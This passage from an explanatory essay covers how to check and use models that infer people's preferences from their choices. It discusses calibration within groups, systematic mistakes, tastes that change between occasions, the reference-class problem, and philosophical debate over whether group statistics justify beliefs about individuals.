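If every record of choices is as common as the model predicts, the fractions all equal 1 and the average posterior equals the fitted distribution p(w). If the two differ, some records are more common than the model predicts. For example, if more people always choose A than the model predicts, the average posterior will give more weight to strong tastes for A than the fitted distribution does.

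Revelt and Train list four possible causes of a mismatch: a wrong model, too few random draws, too few people, or a search that stopped at a local peak. They found one mismatch among their electricity customers. When they assumed that tastes followed a normal, uniform or triangular distribution, the customers' average dislike of prices that vary by time of day or season didn't match the fitted population average. It was closer to the average from the better-fitting lognormal version, because the individual choices were pulling the estimates away from a distribution with the wrong shape.

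The mismatch appeared only when Revelt and Train allowed for uncertainty about the population parameters, and they say they don't know why. For the normal version, math partly explains why there was no mismatch without that uncertainty. The mean of the best-fitting normal distribution must equal the average of the individual means, and its variance must match in the same way. Comparing means and variances at the best estimate will therefore show no mismatch even if the true distribution isn't normal. This doesn't explain why a mismatch appeared once they included the uncertainty.

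Researchers should therefore compare the whole shapes of the two distributions, which requires many choices per person. In the earlier example of two camps at +2 and −2, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 3.4 predicted pairs of choices correctly, so it would pass this check perfectly if each person made only two choices. With 50 choices each, the individual posteriors would gather around +2 and −2, and their average would dip in the middle, where the fitted normal peaks.

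### New choices and new people

The third check is to predict choices that the researcher kept out of the fitting. These can be further choices by people whose earlier choices were used in the fitting, or choices by new people, and the results can differ greatly. For the two types of commuter described earlier, who buy the fast ticket with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a model can correctly predict 90 per cent of new choices by people with long records, but only half of newcomers' first choices.

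If a researcher tests the model on a random tenth of all the purchases, nearly everyone in the test will also have purchases in the data used to fit the model. To test predictions for new people, the researcher has to set aside every purchase made by some of the people. The model can then predict each person's first purchase, and use what that person actually bought to help predict the next. The pattern of correct and incorrect predictions can suggest where the model is going wrong.

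| New choices by known people | A newcomer's first choice | The newcomer's next choices | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | The wrong amount of variation between people |
| Good | Poor | Good | A distribution with the wrong shape, stretched to match people's consistency |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Newcomers from a different population |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The wrong utility function or choice rule, or unstable tastes |

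Testing a model only on people whose earlier choices were used to fit it can miss serious errors. Becker and colleagues gave each of their simulated people eight more choices. In the population described in the table of cars, the model with stable tastes assigned the chosen option an average probability of 0.535, and the model with changing tastes assigned it 0.540. The difference is only 0.005, even though the model with stable tastes had misestimated the average taste by 10 per cent.

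The number of people in the test matters more than the number of choices. If 20 of the commuters make 50 choices each, the overall share of fast tickets has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 choices as independent would give 1.6 points, and a sample that happened to include many people who strongly prefer the fast train would then look like proof that the model was wrong.

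### Calibration, overall and within groups

The fourth check is calibration. A learner is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. If its forecasts near 0 and 1 are wrong too often, the learner is overconfident, and may have ignored its uncertainty about the population or treated changeable tastes as fixed. If events forecast at 0.7 happen 85 per cent of the time and those forecast at 0.3 happen 15 per cent of the time, the forecasts are too cautious, perhaps because the learner has shrunk individual estimates too far. Forecasts that are too high at every level suggest a change that affects all of them, such as a change in the season or in the kind of people arriving.

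Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the passengers are commuters, of whom 80 per cent buy fast tickets, and half are tourists, of whom 40 per cent do. A learner that gives everyone a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated overall, but its predictions are 20 points too low for commuters and 20 points too high for tourists. So the researcher should also check calibration within groups, including groups defined by people's first choices and by the length of their records.

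Computer scientists call forecasts multicalibrated if they are right on average in every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. One way to get there is to find a group whose average forecast is wrong, correct its forecasts and repeat. Each correction reduces the mean squared error, so the process must end. In the example, correcting the tourists' forecasts from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces their mean squared error by 0.04.

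Forecasts for some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. With 100 groups of 50 people each and forecasts of 0.6, the observed rate will typically differ from the forecast by more than 14 percentage points in about five groups, even if the forecasts are perfect. The researcher should therefore check that an apparent error recurs in new people before correcting it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

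Softmax models people's departures from their best option as random. But people also depart from it systematically, for example because of a false belief or a temptation, and the learner can then infer a preference they don't have.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example of people looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Both may prefer the café, but only Beth foresaw the temptation and planned around it.

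The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + k × d. When k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting, foresight and random noise together.

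In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's long route to the café once. The model that includes temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. Under a model without temptation, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the trip to the café was treated as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so it isn't clear that a majority of people would choose it.

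Other participants explained such routes by temptation when they already had evidence that the person liked the café. Without this evidence, they more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer branch was open. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard and acknowledge that alternatives are needed. Their experiments show that people allow for these mistakes, but not that the resulting inferences about real people's preferences are correct.

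The danger grows when a learner pools data from people who share a mistake. Suppose every passenger values an hour at £30, but the station's noticeboard wrongly lists the fast train as saving only 20 minutes. Passengers think the saving is worth £10, which equals the extra fare, so half of them buy the fast ticket. A learner given the true saving of an hour will estimate that passengers value an hour at £10. Data from more passengers will reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it, and the learner will apply the same £10 to every newcomer.

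The checks on real data would not reveal this error. Newcomers read the same noticeboard, so half of them buy the fast ticket, as predicted, and the forecasts are calibrated. The forecasts fail only when the station corrects the board. With β = 0.1, the true share of fast tickets then rises to 88 per cent, while the learner still predicts 50 per cent.

Adding beliefs to the model isn't enough, because the learner can't tell from the original choices whether people value an hour at £30 and are misinformed or value it at £10 and are well informed. The learner could ask passengers how long they think the journey takes, or give the correct time to a random half of them. If only that half buys more fast tickets, the earlier choices reflected a false belief.

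The mistake may not matter if a learner is used only to predict behaviour and conditions stay the same, but it does matter if the learner acts on people's behalf. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Tastes that change between occasions

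Someone who is late for a meeting may care more about speed than they did yesterday. Becker and colleagues looked for such changes among 357 people in Basel, who recorded 10,202 trips by car, public transport or bicycle, or on foot. One model let sensitivity to travel time differ between people, and another also let it change from trip to trip.

The second model fitted much better, with a log-likelihood 401 points higher for one extra parameter. The estimated median value of travel time rose from 8 to 14 Swiss francs an hour. On a logarithmic scale, sensitivity to time varied as much between one person's trips as between people, with a standard deviation of 0.82 in each case. So knowing a person's usual sensitivity exactly would remove only about half the uncertainty, measured as variance, about their sensitivity on a particular trip.

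These figures measure how well the model fits the data, not how well it predicts new people's choices. The cause of the changes in taste is also uncertain, because the data contained little about each trip. If people mind a slow bus only on days when they are carrying heavy shopping, their tastes may be stable and the model may lack a variable for luggage. Recording luggage would then improve the forecasts, whereas random changes in taste would limit how accurate any forecast could be.

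The timing of errors can help identify a change of taste. If forecasts based on yesterday's purchases are calibrated but those based on year-old purchases are overconfident, tastes have probably drifted. The learner should then give old choices less weight and, for people it hasn't seen recently, gradually move its predictions back towards the population average.

### When a newcomer's taste is rare

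Suppose 98 per cent of a population pick A with probability 0.95 and 2 per cent pick it with probability 0.05. A newcomer's first choice is B. Of every 10,000 newcomers, 490 from the majority and 190 from the minority will pick B first, so this newcomer probably belongs to the majority. The probability that they will pick A next is 0.70. If they pick B again, it falls to 0.16.

The forecast of 0.70 is calibrated, because 70 per cent of people who start with B will pick A next. But no individual has a probability near 0.70. For a member of the minority, the true probability is 0.05, and a shop that acts on the forecast will give them the wrong thing even though they have already shown what they want.

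A learner can also miss the minority, because a study of 50 people has a 36 per cent chance of including no one from the minority. The usual measure of accuracy may not reveal the omission, because models with and without the minority both predict A as the most likely pick for everyone's first two choices. Checking calibration among people who first picked B does reveal it, because the model without the minority predicts that 95 per cent of them will pick A next, but only 70 per cent do.

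### Which group a newcomer belongs to

The forecast for a rare taste depends on the 98 per cent figure, which describes one population, but a newcomer belongs to many. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek set out the resulting reference-class problem, in which an event can be classified in several ways and its probability may change with the classification. For example, if 30 per cent of students and 80 per cent of business travellers buy the fast ticket, those figures don't determine the probability that a student travelling on business will buy it.

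Hájek argued that the problem affects Bayesians as well as people who define probabilities as frequencies. A Bayesian can say that the probability is just a degree of belief, but still needs a reason to hold that degree rather than another. Devanesan (2023) makes the same point about doctors in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts about the patient should determine it.

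Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because each trait added to the group's definition leaves fewer people to learn from, until the group contains only the newcomer. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence, argues that a group with a single member is no longer a reference class, because it has lost the generality that made it useful.

The usual Bayesian reply is to model several groupings at once. Suppose half of all passengers buy the fast ticket. Being a student then multiplies the odds by 3/7, and travelling on business multiplies them by 4. If neither trait changes the effect of the other, the odds that a student travelling on business buys the fast ticket are 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63.

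The traits' effects may interact, so the learner should also use any data on the combination. Suppose it has observed five students travelling on business, one of whom bought a fast ticket. As with the marbles, it can treat the 0.63 forecast as if it came from imaginary earlier passengers, 63% of whom bought fast tickets. With ten of them, the forecast becomes (6.3 + 1) / 15 = 0.49. With two, it becomes (1.3 + 1) / 7 = 0.32. The learner can estimate how many imaginary passengers to use by checking how far other combinations, such as retired tourists, depart from the forecasts based on their separate traits.

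The grouping also matters less as the newcomer makes more choices. Suppose one clerk starts from the students' 30 per cent and another from the business travellers' 80 per cent, and each gives that starting rate the weight of two purchases. After the newcomer has bought six fast tickets in ten trips, the clerks forecast a 55 and a 63 per cent chance that the next ticket will be fast.

Data on many newcomers can also settle some disagreements between models. Suppose that, among the people for whom one model gives a much higher probability than another, the first model's forecasts average 0.8 and the second's 0.4. At least one model's average must then be off by at least 20 points, and the actual choices will show which. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein turned this into a procedure in 2023. It repeatedly corrects the models, improving accuracy each time, until they nearly agree about nearly everyone,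 but it can't guarantee agreement about any particular person.

Choosing which traits to record and which combinations to consider takes judgement. So does deciding whether the newcomer resembles the people in the data in the ways that matter. Jessica (2024), in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, quotes the statisticians John Tukey and Jerome Cornfield on this last step. A geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly can draw statistical conclusions only about that race. Extending them to the whole species, or to other insects, may well be wise, but the statistics don't justify it.

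A learner with data from many stations can treat them as draws from a larger population of stations, with its own average and spread, and then make a suitably uncertain forecast for a new station. But this assumes that the new station is exchangeable with the others, so the learner still has to decide whether it belongs to that larger population.

### Whether group statistics can justify a belief about one person

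Some philosophers deny that group statistics alone can justify a belief about an individual, even when the forecast is accurate, and they often argue from legal cases. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, describes an event with 500 spectators but only 25 paid tickets. Alfred was there, so the probability that he didn't pay is 0.95. A civil court only has to find that he more likely than not owes the money, yet it seems wrong to make him pay on this evidence.

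In another of Bolinger's cases, a bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90 per cent of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that basis. But if two companies owned equal numbers of buses and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time said the bus was blue, holding the company liable would seem acceptable. The company is less likely to be responsible in the second case, so probability alone can't explain the difference.

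One explanation is that the witness's statement depends on which bus was there, while the company's market share would be the same either way. The clerk's forecast for a newcomer who hasn't chosen anything yet has the same weakness as the market share, because it is the same whatever the newcomer wants. The newcomer's first purchase gives the clerk information about their tastes, because people with different tastes tend to buy different things.

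But interpreting evidence about an individual also requires assumptions about the population. If 90 per cent of the buses are blue and the same witness says the bus was green, the probability that it was blue is still 0.69. For the same reason, the newcomer who picked B once will probably pick A next. A learner that ignores what it knows about the population has to use some other prior, which is also an assumption about what people are like. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough for a court.

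The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has questioned whether using statistics about people conflicts with treating them as individuals. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about their groups. On this view, the mistake is to ignore what else one could easily know about the person.

A case that Bolinger takes from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin shows that fault. Franklin was one of the few Black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were Black. A woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The attendants all wore uniforms, and he did not. Suppose that 95 of every 100 Black men in the club were attendants and that one attendant in a hundred was out of uniform. The probability that a Black man without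 a uniform was an attendant would be 0.16. On these numbers, the woman's belief was not even accurate, because she used the wrong reference class.

Bolinger mostly sets this problem aside and supposes that the evidence did make the belief probable. Several objections would remain.

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, which is whether it applies to new cases. Suppose 90 per cent of students buy slow tickets, but only because the student discount excludes fast trains. The statistic is accurate, but a clerk who takes it as a fact about what students want will be wrong as soon as the discount changes. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* similarly argues that projecting a social group's statistics into the future is harder than it seems, whether the aim is to defend racial profiling or affirmative action. A model of tastes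 and prices can separate the effect of the discount from the students' preferences, provided that fares have varied enough.

Acting on a statistic can also stop the learner from discovering the statistic's limits. Munton argues in a 2023 paper (abstract in the Diversity Reading List) that following the evidence about how things are may make it harder to learn how they could be. For example, a clerk who never mentions the fast train to students will not find out which of them would have taken it.

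Bolinger mainly argues that merely probable evidence justifies accepting a claim only if certainty would not change what one should do. Accepting a claim, unlike giving it a high probability, means ignoring the chance that it is false and no longer looking for evidence. Suppose a shop is 95 per cent sure that a customer wants A, and asking would cost £1. If sending the wrong item costs £10, the expected loss from not asking is 50p, so the shop should send A, as it would if it were certain. It may then take the customer's preference for granted. If the wrong item costs £100, the expected loss is £5, so the shop should ask, and the same evidence does not justify taking the preference for granted.

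This objection applies to a system that rounds the forecast of 0.95 up to 1 and stops asking, not to the forecast itself. Many recommendation systems in effect do this when they show each person only the most likely option.

Sarah Moss similarly holds that the moral risk of a judgement affects whether it is justified. *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, a 2023 thesis, objects that such accounts usually assume the statistics are good evidence and attribute the fault to the moral circumstances. In cases such as racial profiling, the statistics themselves may be unreliable. The same objection could be made against Bolinger's account where it accepts the probability, though she warns that a different reference class could change that probability.

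Fairness also matters, because a small error can become serious when the same people suffer it repeatedly. Suppose everyone visits 50 shops, and 2 per cent of all visits lead to a wrong assumption. If the errors are random, each person can expect about one. If the shops all rely on the same visible trait, 2 per cent of people may face the error in every shop while everyone else avoids it. Bolinger argues that mistaking Franklin for staff was a small affront on its own, but part of a pattern that denies Black Americans status and opportunities. She thinks the complaint is weaker when people choose the signal themselves. If Franklin had worn an attendant's uniform to a Halloween party, the same mistake would not have wronged him.

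Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. A single forecast for commuters and tourists was 20 points wrong for each group, and if tourists were a small minority, nearly all of the error would fall on them. People may reasonably disagree about when a more accurate forecast justifies using a trait such as race or sex, and they can't settle that by checking calibration.

Asking people directly avoids some of this conflict. In the population where 2 per cent usually pick B, the learner could give every newcomer one choice and offer a second only to those who picked B. Seven per cent of newcomers would get a second choice, based on their first answer rather than their appearance. Ninety per cent of the minority would pick B both times, and the learner would then expect them to prefer B.
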